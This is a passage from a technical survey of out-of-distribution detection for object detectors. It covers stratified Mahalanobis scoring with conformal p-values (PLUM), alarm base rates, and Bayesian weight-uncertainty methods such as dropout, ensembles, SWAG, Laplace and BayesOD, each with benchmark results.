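Box size is an obvious way to group detections. In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) found that how often detections with the same confidence are correct depends on box size. They proved that this lowers average precision, which is highest when a detector ranks its boxes by their true chance of being correct. Their first correction split the boxes of each class into three size groups and replaced each confidence with the success rate of its confidence bin. This lowered the mAP of CenterNet, a single-stage detector, from 40.1% to 35.7%, partly because all boxes in a bin ended up tied. A version that preserved the order within each size group and put equal numbers of boxes in each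 bin raised mAP to 40.4%. Grouping by size is therefore worth doing only if it preserves the ranking within each group.

Lee and colleagues measure how OOD scores vary across strata, which are groups of boxes that have similar sizes and either all touch the image border or all don't. With the usual single threshold, the energy score rejects 13% of the detections of known objects in its worst stratum on PASCAL VOC and 53% on BDD100K. The figures for softmax confidence are similar, at 13% and 46%.

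On BDD100K, a threshold can look correct overall and still fail like this. About 87% of the dataset's 206,339 known detections are small boxes away from the border, so these largely determine the 95% threshold. Boxes in the other strata, such as a truck close to the camera or a car half out of the frame, have almost no effect on it, though they are often the ones a driver would care about most.

### PLUM from feature map to alarm

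Lee and colleagues propose PLUM (Pooled, Leveled, Unit-norm Mahalanobis), which scores detections from a frozen detector and sets the alarm level separately in each stratum.

PLUM uses the 2,048-channel feature map from the last stage of the backbone, which is res5 in the benchmark's ResNet-50. For each detection, PLUM samples this map on a 7 by 7 grid inside the region proposal that the detector classified, then averages the 49 samples. Averaging discards positions within the box, so the result is less sensitive to a loosely fitting box. PLUM then scales the averaged vector to length 1 to get z.

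The scaling step comes from work on image classifiers. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the lengths of feature vectors vary much more, both within and between classes, than a Gaussian model with one shared covariance allows. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes that variation and makes the shared covariance fit better.

Next comes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, as in the previous section but with a different covariance matrix. A covariance for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and half of the VOC training images supply only about 27,000 detections to estimate them from. PLUM therefore mixes the estimate Σ₀ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

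Σ̂ = (1 − ρ) Σ₀ + ρ m I

Here m is the average variance over all directions. The weight ρ comes from a closed formula by Ledoit and Wolf and is larger when the estimate is noisier. In the previous section's example, the standard deviations were 4 and 0.5, so the variances are 16 and 0.25 and their average is 8.1. With a made-up ρ of 0.1, shrinkage changes the variances to 15.2 and 1.04. A box 2 units from the mean in the narrow direction then scores 3.9 instead of 16, while a box 4 units away in the wide direction still scores about 1. Shrinkage mainly affects the narrow directions, where estimation errors distort the scores most.

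PLUM sorts boxes into four size levels by the square root of their area, measured in the pixels that enter the network: below 112, 112 to 224, 224 to 448, and 448 or more. It then splits each level into boxes that touch the border and boxes that don't, which makes eight strata. Within a stratum, the distance still changes with size, so PLUM fits a straight line to the distances of known detections against the logarithm of box area and subtracts the line's value from each new distance. The remainder, r, measures how large a box's distance is for its size.

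Finally, PLUM ranks r among the remainders r_1, ..., r_n of known detections from the same stratum, the reference boxes:

u = (1 + number of reference boxes with r_i ≥ r) / (n + 1)

Suppose the stratum has 199 reference boxes and 3 of them are at least as far out as the new box. Then u = (1 + 3)/(199 + 1) = 0.02, which is below 0.05, so the box triggers an alarm at the 5% level. Lee and colleagues use the negative distance as their score and count the reference boxes that score no higher, which gives the same rank. The previous section's giraffe, which Faster R-CNN labelled "horse", gets a rank of 0.002, while an actual horse gets 0.92.

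All of these quantities come from detections on the ID training images, collected as in the previous section. The class means and the covariance come from the even-numbered images, the lines from half of the odd-numbered ones, and the reference boxes from the other half. At test time PLUM needs no second pass through the network, because the detector already computes the res5 map.

### Where the 5% guarantee comes from

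In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) analyse the same rank formula, which they call a conformal p-value. Its guarantee follows from counting. With 199 reference boxes, u is at most 0.05 when no more than 9 of them are at least as far out as the new box, so the new box is among the 10 farthest of 200. If the new box covers a known object and is exchangeable with the references, meaning every ordering of the 200 values is equally likely, this happens with probability 10/200 = 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.

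The argument holds for any score, whatever the shape of its distribution. Ranking energy within strata, for example, would give the same bound on false alarms. But the bound doesn't measure how many unknown objects the test will detect. A random score would also satisfy it, flagging 5% of both known and unknown boxes.

The 5% is also an average over possible sets of reference boxes. Bates and colleagues warn that someone who draws an "unlucky" set may have a higher rate for as long as they use it. The actual rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for 199 independent references, and about 0.1 points for the 44,333 references in the largest BDD100K stratum. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%, but using them misses more outliers.

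Small strata also limit which alarm levels are possible, because the lowest possible rank with n references is 1/(n + 1). An alarm at the 5% level therefore requires at least 19 references. Lee and colleagues had only 68 references for the largest BDD100K boxes away from the border, so no such box could raise an alarm at the 1% level. This limit also makes it hard to stratify by predicted class, as Guarrera and colleagues' results might suggest doing. Splitting 68 boxes among ten classes leaves about 7 each, and the lowest rank with 7 references is 12.5%. PLUM controls the false-alarm rate for each combination of size and border contact, but one class within a stratum can still have many more false alarms than another.

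### Reference boxes from training images

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which may not hold. PLUM takes its references from the detector's training images, so new cars may look too far out by comparison, as described in the previous section. The false-alarm rate would then exceed 5%.

Lee and colleagues checked for this by ranking the known detections on validation images, which the detector had not seen.

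| How the res5 distance is ranked | False alarms per stratum, VOC | False alarms per stratum, BDD100K | AUROC, VOC | AUROC, BDD100K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All boxes together | 0.05–20.1% | 0.0–36.6% | 74.2% | 94.4% |
| Within size levels | 2.5–6.3% | 3.4–36.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| Within size and border strata | 0.8–7.4% | 2.6–5.3% | 91.8% | 95.9% |
| Full PLUM, with the size line | 0.8–7.5% | 2.6–5.8% | 93.0% | 96.3% |

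Each range shows the lowest and highest false-alarm rates across strata at a nominal 5%, and each AUROC is the mean over COCO and OpenImages unknowns. Adjusting for box size alone gives nearly all of the gain in AUROC. On BDD100K, it does little to correct the false-alarm rate in the worst stratum, small boxes at the image border, but adjusting for border contact as well corrects it.

The 7.5% on VOC is for medium-sized boxes at the border, where, with 362 references, chance variation could explain it. Across both detectors and datasets, at alarm levels of 1%, 5% and 10%, no stratum had more false alarms than would be plausible if the references were exchangeable. In 23 of 93 cases, there were fewer than would be plausible under that assumption. Overfitting to the training images would have produced too many false alarms, so it doesn't seem to have done much harm here.

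However, both sets of images come from the same collection. If a detector is trained in one city and used in another, or trained on daytime scenes and used at night, the cars it detects are not exchangeable with its references, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation also treats boxes as independent, but if one car in a foggy photograph looks unusual, the others probably do too. Using references from held-out photographs taken where the detector will be used would address the change of scene, but those photographs may contain unknown objects, which would make the test too lenient.

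### Which layer to read

In the previous section, the Mahalanobis distance on the detector's last feature vector reached an AUROC of only 58% with COCO unknowns on VOC. PLUM uses nearly the same distance and reaches 91.5%. The difference comes partly from ranking within strata and partly from using features from res5. Lee and colleagues separated these two effects by applying PLUM's distance to every major layer of Faster R-CNN. The benchmark's version of this detector has a feature pyramid, a set of layers after the backbone that combines feature maps of several resolutions. Two fully connected layers then produce each box's final feature vector.

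| Layer, in order of depth | VOC, together | VOC, within strata | BDD100K, together | BDD100K, within strata |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| res2 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 53.5 | 89.6 |
| res3 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 51.8 | 92.3 |
| res4 | 63.5 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| res5, end of backbone | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| Feature pyramid | 53.9 | 82.3 | – | – |
| First fully connected layer | 54.7 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
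| Second fully connected layer | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Logits | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

These are AUROC percentages, averaged over COCO and OpenImages unknowns. Within strata, the distance works better at each successive stage up to res5 and worse after it. On VOC, moving from the last feature vector to res5 adds 15.7 points and ranking the last feature vector within strata adds 6.5, but doing both adds 34.5, more than the sum of the two. Comparing layers with all VOC boxes in one pool would have favored the logits over res5.

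Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the layers' different roles. The backbone provides general features, while all the later layers serve only to find and separate the known classes, so training doesn't push them to preserve whatever distinguishes a fox from a dog. This explanation fits the results for Deformable DETR on VOC, where the backbone reaches 92.9% within strata and the decoder, which produces the detections, reaches 48.8%.

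Another possible explanation is that the backbone's ImageNet training already included many of the benchmark's "unknown" objects, and res5 is the deepest layer that would carry over features from that training. Testing a detector trained from scratch would show how much this matters. The res2 results also call for caution, because this early layer describes local texture and colour, yet it reaches 93.3% on VOC with OpenImages unknowns, against 80.4% with COCO unknowns. It may be responding to the look of the photographs, and Lee and colleagues' test on background boxes suggests that PLUM does so too for the OpenImages photographs.

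The best layer was different for VOS, which trains on synthetic outliers. Du and colleagues tried synthesizing the outliers at several layers, and the layer just before the logits worked best. They reasoned that deeper features discriminate best, which is true of the known classes. A training loss can reshape those features around the outliers, but a distance on a frozen detector is computed from the features as they are.

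### PLUM on the benchmark

The following table compares PLUM with two scores from the previous section, using the same frozen Faster R-CNN and detections. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

| Known classes and source of unknowns | Energy | Nearest neighbours | PLUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC, COCO | 83.6 / 57.4 | 84.7 / 60.3 | 91.5 / 44.2 |
| VOC, OpenImages | 82.6 / 59.7 | 82.0 / 60.8 | 94.5 / 29.2 |
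| BDD100K, COCO | 77.5 / 60.0 | 90.1 / 42.5 | 95.1 / 24.3 |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | 79.2 / 56.0 | 90.8 / 39.4 | 97.5 / 13.9 |

These are large gains for a method that needs no training. Energy and nearest neighbours use neither strata nor the res5 layer here, so the comparison doesn't show that Mahalanobis is the best distance to use with both. On the same four pairings with Deformable DETR, PLUM's AUROC is 90.7%, 95.1%, 93.0% and 95.8%. SIREN, which retrains that detector, reaches 79.0% on the first pairing with nearest-neighbour scoring. This result considerably weakens the previous section's case for retraining Deformable DETR, because that case rested on scores computed from the detector's late features.

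Giving every box size the same false alarm rate does not make unknown objects equally easy to detect at every size. On VOC with COCO unknowns, AUROC is 94% for fairly large boxes away from the image border and 85% for the smallest ones. Boxes cut off by the border are usually harder too, presumably because they show only part of the object.

Deformable DETR on BDD100K is an example of the toy case in which separate thresholds lose. Only 2.7% of its known detections touch the border, compared with 32% of its detections on COCO images and 34% on OpenImages, so border contact alone gives an AUROC of about 65%. With all boxes in one pool, the backbone distance benefits from this difference and reaches 95.8%, while full PLUM reaches 94.4%. The 1.4-point drop probably doesn't matter to an engineer, because the difference in border contact may come more from how the photographs are framed than from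 unfamiliar objects on a road. General photographs often show one object filling the frame, while road scenes show many distant ones.

PLUM comes from a recent preprint, and no independent team appears to have replicated its results, although the code is public. Lee and colleagues state that they used no OOD data to set any part of the method, but the layer comparison supporting their choice of res5 uses the same OOD images as the benchmark results. A test by another group with different unknown objects would be stronger evidence than repeating the same experiments.

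### How many alarms are right

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common unknown objects are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. On BDD100K with COCO unknowns, a threshold that accepts 95% of the 206,339 known detections raises about 10,300 false alarms. At that threshold, PLUM flags 76% of the 2,382 unknown detections, or about 1,800, so about 15% of the roughly 12,100 alarms are correct. The known detections come from 10,000 photographs, so an ordinary road photograph produces about one false alarm on average.

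PLUM is worse at telling known from unknown on VOC with COCO unknowns than on BDD100K, but a larger share of its alarms are right, 44% (679 of 1,537), because unknown detections make up 6.6% of the total there and only 1.1% on BDD100K. These shares reflect how many images Du and colleagues collected for each task, not how often a car encounters unknown objects on the road. As before, some of the alarms counted as false may be real unknown objects.

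Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that watches computers for break-ins. By Bayes' theorem, if a share π of all detections is unknown, the test catches a share d of those, and a share a of known detections raises false alarms, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

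Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. Even if the software caught every attack and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would be false. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such a system can achieve much more than the detection rate does, and that people soon learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong.

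Suppose one detection in a thousand on a real road is unknown. If the alarm catches 76% of unknowns (d = 0.76) with a false-alarm rate of 5% (a = 0.05), 1.5% of alarms are right. Catching every unknown would raise that to only 2%. For half of the alarms to be right at d = 0.76, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.076%. In practice it would have to be even lower, because a stricter alarm level also catches fewer unknowns. Setting the alarm level for a 0.076% rate by ranking takes at least 1,300 reference boxes per stratum, and only two of the eight BDD100K strata have that many when the references come from 10,000 training images.

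The area under the precision-recall curve, with unknown objects as the class to find, does respond to the base rate. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) recommends it when anomalies are rare, though its own tests have one anomaly for every five normal images. The test data still needs a realistic mix of known and unknown objects for the result to reveal much about performance on a road.

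An engineer can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of known boxes that raise an alarm. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For m boxes and a target rate q, it sorts the ranks from low to high, finds the largest k for which the k-th rank is at most kq/m, and flags the k boxes with the lowest ranks. With 20 boxes and a target of 10%, a box needs a rank of 0.005 or less to be flagged on its own. With 199 references, only a box farther out than all of them ranks that low, so the earlier box with a rank of 0.02 would on its own pass as known.

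The ranks depend on each other because they share reference boxes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in this setting, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. The procedure needs all the boxes of a batch at once, whereas a camera delivers them one after another. *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) proposes an algorithm, g-LOND, that controls the false discovery rate as inputs arrive. Lee and colleagues suggest multiple testing across the boxes of an image as a next step for PLUM but have not tried it. Any such control makes alarms more trustworthy by raising fewer of them, so when unknown objects are rare, the detector will mislabel more of them as known objects.

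## Estimating uncertainty over the detector's weights

PLUM and the scores before it all come from one set of trained weights. If an engineer trains the same detector twice from different random starts, the two networks will have about the same mAP but different weights, and many other sets of weights would fit the labelled boxes just as well. All of these networks label dogs as dogs because training penalised any other label, but training did not constrain how they label an unknown object such as a fox. If several of these networks disagree about a box, the object in it may be unfamiliar.

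Such disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data, so more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image itself. For example, a distant blur that could be a dog or a sheep stays ambiguous however many examples of each the training set contains.

### Averaging over weights

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights θ before training. The training data D turn the prior into the posterior p(θ | D), which is high for weights that fit the data well. The prediction for a box x is then an average over the posterior:

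p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/T) Σ_t p(y | x, θ_t)

The right-hand side replaces the integral with T sets of weights drawn from the posterior. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that ordinary training looks only for the posterior's highest point. The usual penalty on large weights acts as the prior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with millions of weights, so the methods below differ mainly in how they produce plausible samples from it.

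### Total entropy and disagreement

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

For T samples with predictions p_1, ..., p_T and average p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) + disagreement

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much knowing the right weights would reveal about the label. It is zero when all samples give the same probabilities. Here are two boxes, two samples and two classes:

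| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy per sample | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The box in the top row could be the blurred animal that might be a dog or a sheep, where every network is uncertain. In the bottom row, each network is confident but their predictions differ, as one would hope for an unknown object such as a fox. A threshold on total entropy can't distinguish the two boxes. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) credits Everett and colleagues with showing in 2022 that mutual information is far better than total entropy for OOD detection. The dropout experiments and BayesOD, discussed below, all use total entropy, so they provide little evidence of how well disagreement alone would work.

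### Monte Carlo dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout is a training technique that sets each feature in a layer to zero at random, often with probability 0.5, and scales up the rest to compensate. Practitioners normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same image through the network several times. Each pass drops different features, which has the same effect as deleting the weights attached to them, so each pass counts as one weight sample. Only the weights next to a dropout layer vary. The layers before the first dropout layer give the same output every time, so an implementation can compute them once and repeat only the later layers.

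It is debatable whether these samples come from an approximate posterior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that a sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. They find it more natural to see dropout as averaging many networks that share weights.

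A more practical difficulty is that the method needs a network trained with dropout. According to *Out-of-distribution Object Detection through Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), modern networks rarely use dropout because batch normalisation has replaced it. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature to mean 0 and variance 1. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and keeps running averages of both for use at test time.

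Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, worked out why the two techniques clash. Take a feature with mean c and variance v. Dropout keeps it with probability p and divides it by p, which leaves the mean unchanged but makes the variance

(c² + v)/p − c²

With c = 1, v = 1 and p = 0.5, the feature's variance during training is 3, and a batch-normalisation layer placed after the dropout stores that value. When dropout is turned off at test time, the variance returns to 1, so the layer scales the feature down too far. The error can grow through later layers.

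Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time, so this mismatch does not arise in a network trained with dropout. In a frozen detector trained without it, the mismatch is reversed, because the layer has stored a variance of 1 but now receives inputs with a variance of 3. Part of the difference between passes will then come from the damage the added noise does to the network rather than from gaps in the training data.

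Retraining with dropout corrects the stored batch-normalisation variances for sampling passes but leaves them wrong for an ordinary pass, where dropout is off. *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) recalculates the variances with dropout off, which would make them wrong for sampling, so a detector that runs both kinds of pass needs two sets of variances. Li and colleagues also tried placing dropout after the last batch-normalisation layer, which avoids the problem. In Faster R-CNN, that could mean the fully connected layers near the output, provided they have no batch normalisation of their own. The samples would then reflect only the uncertainty in those layers, with the backbone's features taken as certain.

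### Deep ensembles

An ensemble avoids these difficulties by training several complete networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each network from different random weights, with the data in a different order, and average the predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks by default. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

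Ensembles often do better than dropout. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites Fort and colleagues' explanation that separately trained networks make less correlated predictions. Samples that share nearly all their weights tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging or comparing them reveals little.

Part of this advantage may disappear in object detection, because five detectors built from the same ImageNet-trained backbone have different random starts only in the layers added for detection. Training five backbones independently would make the detectors differ more, but would take much more compute. Even with a shared backbone, training Faster R-CNN five times on VOC would take over 10 hours at the 2.1 hours per run reported for SIREN's experiments, and every new image would have to pass through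 all five detectors.

### SWAG

SWAG, by Maddox and colleagues, gets its samples from one training run. It takes a trained network and continues training at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around among good solutions instead of settling. At regular intervals it records the weights θ_i and updates two running averages, one of the weights and one of their squares. After T snapshots these give a mean and a variance for every weight:

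θ_SWA = (1/T) Σ_i θ_i

Σ_diag = (1/T) Σ_i θ_i² − θ_SWA²

Separate variances ignore how weights move together. Suppose two weights alternate between (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). Each has a variance of 0.01, but their sum is always 2. Sampling them separately would produce (1.1, 1.1) as readily as (1.1, 0.9), although training never visited a point with that sum. SWAG therefore also stores the last K deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D. To draw a new network, it computes

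θ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^(1/2) z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂

Here z₁ contains one standard normal random number per weight, and z₂ contains K of them. Half of the covariance comes from the separate variances and half from the recorded joint movements.

This requires K + 2 stored copies of the network. A Faster R-CNN with around 40 million weights takes up 160 megabytes, so K = 20 would need about 3.5 gigabytes, though the copies don't have to be kept on the graphics card. For ImageNet classifiers, Maddox and colleagues trained for 10 more epochs (passes through the training data), took four snapshots per epoch and used 30 samples at test time. They also recalculated the batch-normalisation statistics for every sample on 10% of the training images, which would be about 1,650 images on VOC. An engineer could do this once and reuse the same 30 networks, but each new photograph would still have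 to be run through all 30.

On CIFAR-100, one SWAG run predicted known classes about as well as an ensemble of five ordinary networks. Its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.660, compared with 0.648 for the ensemble of five and 0.692 for an ensemble of three. The SWAG paper also tested out-of-distribution detection with a classifier trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. SWAG and dropout best separated the prediction entropies of known and unknown images, but the test used whole images and didn't require locating objects.

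SWAG can only sample weights from the part of weight space that training passes through. Maddox and colleagues expect it to underestimate the variance in random directions, because the recorded path covers very few of the millions of directions. If the networks that disagree about a fox lie in a direction the path doesn't cover, SWAG is unlikely to sample any of them.

### The Laplace approximation

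The Laplace approximation keeps the trained weights and estimates how far each could move before the fit to the training data worsened. It assumes a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights, with the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix (the Hessian) as its covariance. For a single weight with a curvature of 100, the variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. With a curvature of 1, the standard deviation is 1, because the data hardly constrain the weight.

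*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that this requires no retraining, but that the Hessian is difficult to compute. For 40 million weights, the matrix would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Common shortcuts keep only the diagonal, use a low-rank approximation, or approximate each layer's block as the Kronecker product of two small matrices.

Restricting the method to the last classification layer means it needs much less computation and memory. With 1,024 features and 21 outputs for VOC, that layer has about 21,500 weights, and its two Kronecker factors have about a million entries in total. A box's feature vector stays the same for every sample, so each new sample requires repeating one matrix multiplication.

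There is a close link between this version and the distance scores. If the weight vector of a class has covariance S, the logit for a box with feature vector z has variance

zᵀ S z

Under the Laplace approximation, S is roughly the inverse of a weighted sum of products of training features. The logit therefore varies most between samples when z points in a direction that is rare among the features of known objects. A Mahalanobis distance would also be large there. That distance performed badly on this same layer in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and sampling only the last layer may have the same weakness.

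### Matching boxes between samples

Averaging samples is harder for a detector than for an image classifier, which returns one prediction per image. A detector returns a list of boxes, and the number and positions of the boxes can differ between passes. In one example from *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017), a single pass gave 9 detections and 42 dropout passes gave 393. The method had to group the detections that belonged to the same object before averaging them.

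They grouped boxes with a mutual IoU of at least 0.95. In cluttered scenes, a looser limit such as 0.8 often merged boxes from neighbouring objects. This can create false disagreement, for example when one group contains a pedestrian from some passes and the bicycle beside her from others. The strict limit instead splits single objects into several groups, and the 393 detections formed 29 groups.

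Averaging can hide the fact that a box appeared in only some of the passes. If 3 passes out of 20 put a box on the moose and the average covers only those 3, the result can look confident even though the other 17 found nothing. *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022), which merges detections from several output heads of a single network, keeps a group of detections only if more than half of the heads contribute to it. That rule removes unstable boxes, but it would also remove the box on a real obstacle in the road, such as the moose.

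For a two-stage detector, an engineer can avoid matching boxes across samples by running the detector once, keeping its boxes, and resampling only the layers that classify them. Every sample then scores the same boxes, so the samples can't be used to measure whether the boxes themselves are stable.

### Dropout sampling in SSD

Miller and colleagues tested dropout on SSD, a single-stage detector whose VGG-16 backbone predates the widespread use of batch normalisation and was already trained with dropout. They fine-tuned the detector on COCO and tested it on 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of them unknown to the detector. They accepted a group of detections if the entropy of its averaged probabilities was below a threshold, and counted an open-set error for each accepted group that did not overlap a known object.

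F1 combines precision and recall on known objects, and higher is better.

| Detector | Passes | Best F1 | Recall at best F1 | Open-set errors at best F1 | Open-set errors at F1 = 0.220 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | 1 | 0.220 | 0.165 | 18,331 | 18,331 |
| SSD with entropy threshold | 1 | 0.227 | 0.160 | 12,638 | – |
| SSD with dropout sampling | 10 | 0.270 | 0.214 | 20,991 | 8,225 |
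| SSD with dropout sampling | 20 | 0.292 | 0.244 | 24,922 | 8,313 |
| SSD with dropout sampling | 42 | 0.309 | 0.278 | 32,034 | 9,256 |

At the F1 of plain SSD, ten dropout passes cut open-set errors by 55%, but much of that cut comes from using an entropy threshold. Plain SSD with an entropy threshold made 12,638 open-set errors at a slightly higher F1, so dropout itself accounts for a cut of at most about 35%. At each detector's best F1, open-set errors rose with the number of passes, and 42 passes produced 75% more than plain SSD. Repeated passes find more objects of every sort, including unknown objects that the detector labels wrongly, and the strict grouping can count one such object several times.

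More passes therefore mostly helped the detector find known objects. It rejected unknown ones as well with 10 passes as with 42. If the whole network runs each time, at 0.05 seconds per pass, 10 passes take half a second and 42 take over two seconds. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, give this delay as a reason to avoid dropout in practice.

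### How the choice of grouping changed the results

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) kept dropout and SSD but varied how detections were grouped. They trained on VOC, used 20 passes, and tested on 4,952 VOC photographs, 918 COCO photographs without any VOC class, and 2,899 underwater pictures of marine life and artefacts.

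Their main measure, the uncertainty error, is the average of the share of correct detections that the entropy threshold rejects and the share of incorrect detections that it accepts. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. Each column compares the correct detections with a different set of incorrect ones.

| Grouping | Mistakes on VOC images | COCO unknowns | Underwater unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
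| None (one pass) | 22.7% | 23.5% | 16.2% |
| IoU of at least 0.95 | 22.2% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| IoU of at least 0.95, same label | 21.6% | 17.8% | 9.9% |
| IoU of at least 0.9, same label, one box per pass | 20.7% | 20.2% | 10.3% |
| Density of box corners (HDBSCAN) | 21.3% | 22.7% | 12.7% |

With a poor grouping method, 20 passes were hardly better than one on the COCO unknowns. The best grouping method lowered the error by 5.7 points and raised AUROC from 85% to 90%. This AUROC isn't comparable with the 2022 benchmark's, even though the image sets are similar, because the known examples here include only correct detections. The error also assumes the best threshold for each test set, which an engineer without unknown examples could not find. Underwater pictures were much easier than COCO photographs, so a test with very strange unknowns can make a method look better than it would be on ordinary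 street scenes.

The best-performing rule groups boxes only if they have the same top label. In the earlier example, it would put (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) into separate groups, each with an entropy of 0.20, so both would look confident. The rule therefore discards the disagreement between labels that was supposed to reveal unknown objects. Its better results suggest that dropout helped here mainly by smoothing the probabilities within each label.

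### BayesOD

*BayesOD* (Harakeh, Smart and Waslander, 2019) deals with the matching problem by comparing samples before suppressing duplicates. It builds on the single-stage detector RetinaNet, which makes a prediction for every anchor, a reference box that is the same in every pass. BayesOD runs 10 dropout passes and averages each anchor's boxes and class probabilities. For the box coordinates, it sums two covariances, one measured between the passes (epistemic) and one that the network learns to predict for each box (aleatoric). Learning the aleatoric covariance requires a different training loss, so an existing detector needs retraining.

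BayesOD combines the anchors in each cluster, giving more weight to those with less variance, whereas non-maximum suppression would keep only the best one. If one anchor puts the left edge of a box at pixel 100 with a variance of 4 and another puts it at 106 with a variance of 16, the combined edge is at 101.2 with a variance of 3.2. To combine the class predictions, BayesOD draws 30 labels from each anchor's class probabilities and adds up the counts.

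The calculation treats anchors as independent evidence, though neighbouring anchors cover nearly the same pixels. If ten of them misclassify a moose as a pedestrian, the combined prediction can be very confident.

Harakeh and colleagues tested all methods with RetinaNet. The measure was again the uncertainty error, here computed from the entropy of the class probabilities and averaged over classes.

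| Trained on, tested on | One pass | Dropout, boxes grouped after suppression | BayesOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDD100K, BDD100K | 28.5% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| BDD100K, KITTI | 20.7% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| COCO, COCO | 25.8% | 28.7% | 24.1% |
| COCO, VOC | 29.6% | 29.4% | 24.2% |

The middle column shows the approach used in the SSD experiments. It did worse than a single pass on three of the four tests and took about four times as long. BayesOD beat both, but an ablation on COCO shows that dropout contributed little. Without dropout, its class error rose from 24.1% to 25.6%, and its error based on box position fell from 30.2% to 29.0%. With ordinary non-maximum suppression, the error based on box position rose to 43.2%, so most of the improvement in box uncertainty estimates came from combining anchors, which needs no weight samples. Harakeh and colleagues conclude that dropout might not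 be a good way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in detectors.

None of these tests evaluates unknown objects separately. KITTI is another set of road scenes with the same classes, and COCO includes all the VOC classes. The error measures how well entropy finds wrong detections in general, many of which are familiar objects with the wrong label or a badly placed box.

### What each method costs

| Method | Extra training | Passes per image | Weights that vary |
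| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo dropout | none if the detector has dropout, otherwise fine-tuning | 10 to 42 in the tests above | layers next to dropout |
| Deep ensemble | one full run per network | 5 by default | all |
| SWAG | some further epochs | 30 in the original tests | all |
| Laplace approximation | none, but a curvature estimate on the training data | one per sample, or one in total if only the last layer varies | whichever layers the estimate covers |
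| BayesOD | full run with a new loss | 10 | layers next to dropout |

If a working detector must not be changed, the Laplace approximation is the most natural choice because its samples are centred on the existing weights. SWAG centres them on a new average of the weights, so an engineer would have to recheck mAP and behaviour on known classes.

### Unknown objects on which the samples agree

Even perfect samples from the posterior could agree on an unknown object. A zebra is shaped like a horse, so any network that recognises horses well will probably detect many horse features in it. Adding more horses to the training set narrows the range of weights that fit the data, which can make the samples agree more strongly on zebras even though the network has never trained on one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that even exact Bayesian averaging carries no guarantee when the test data come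 from a different distribution than the training data.

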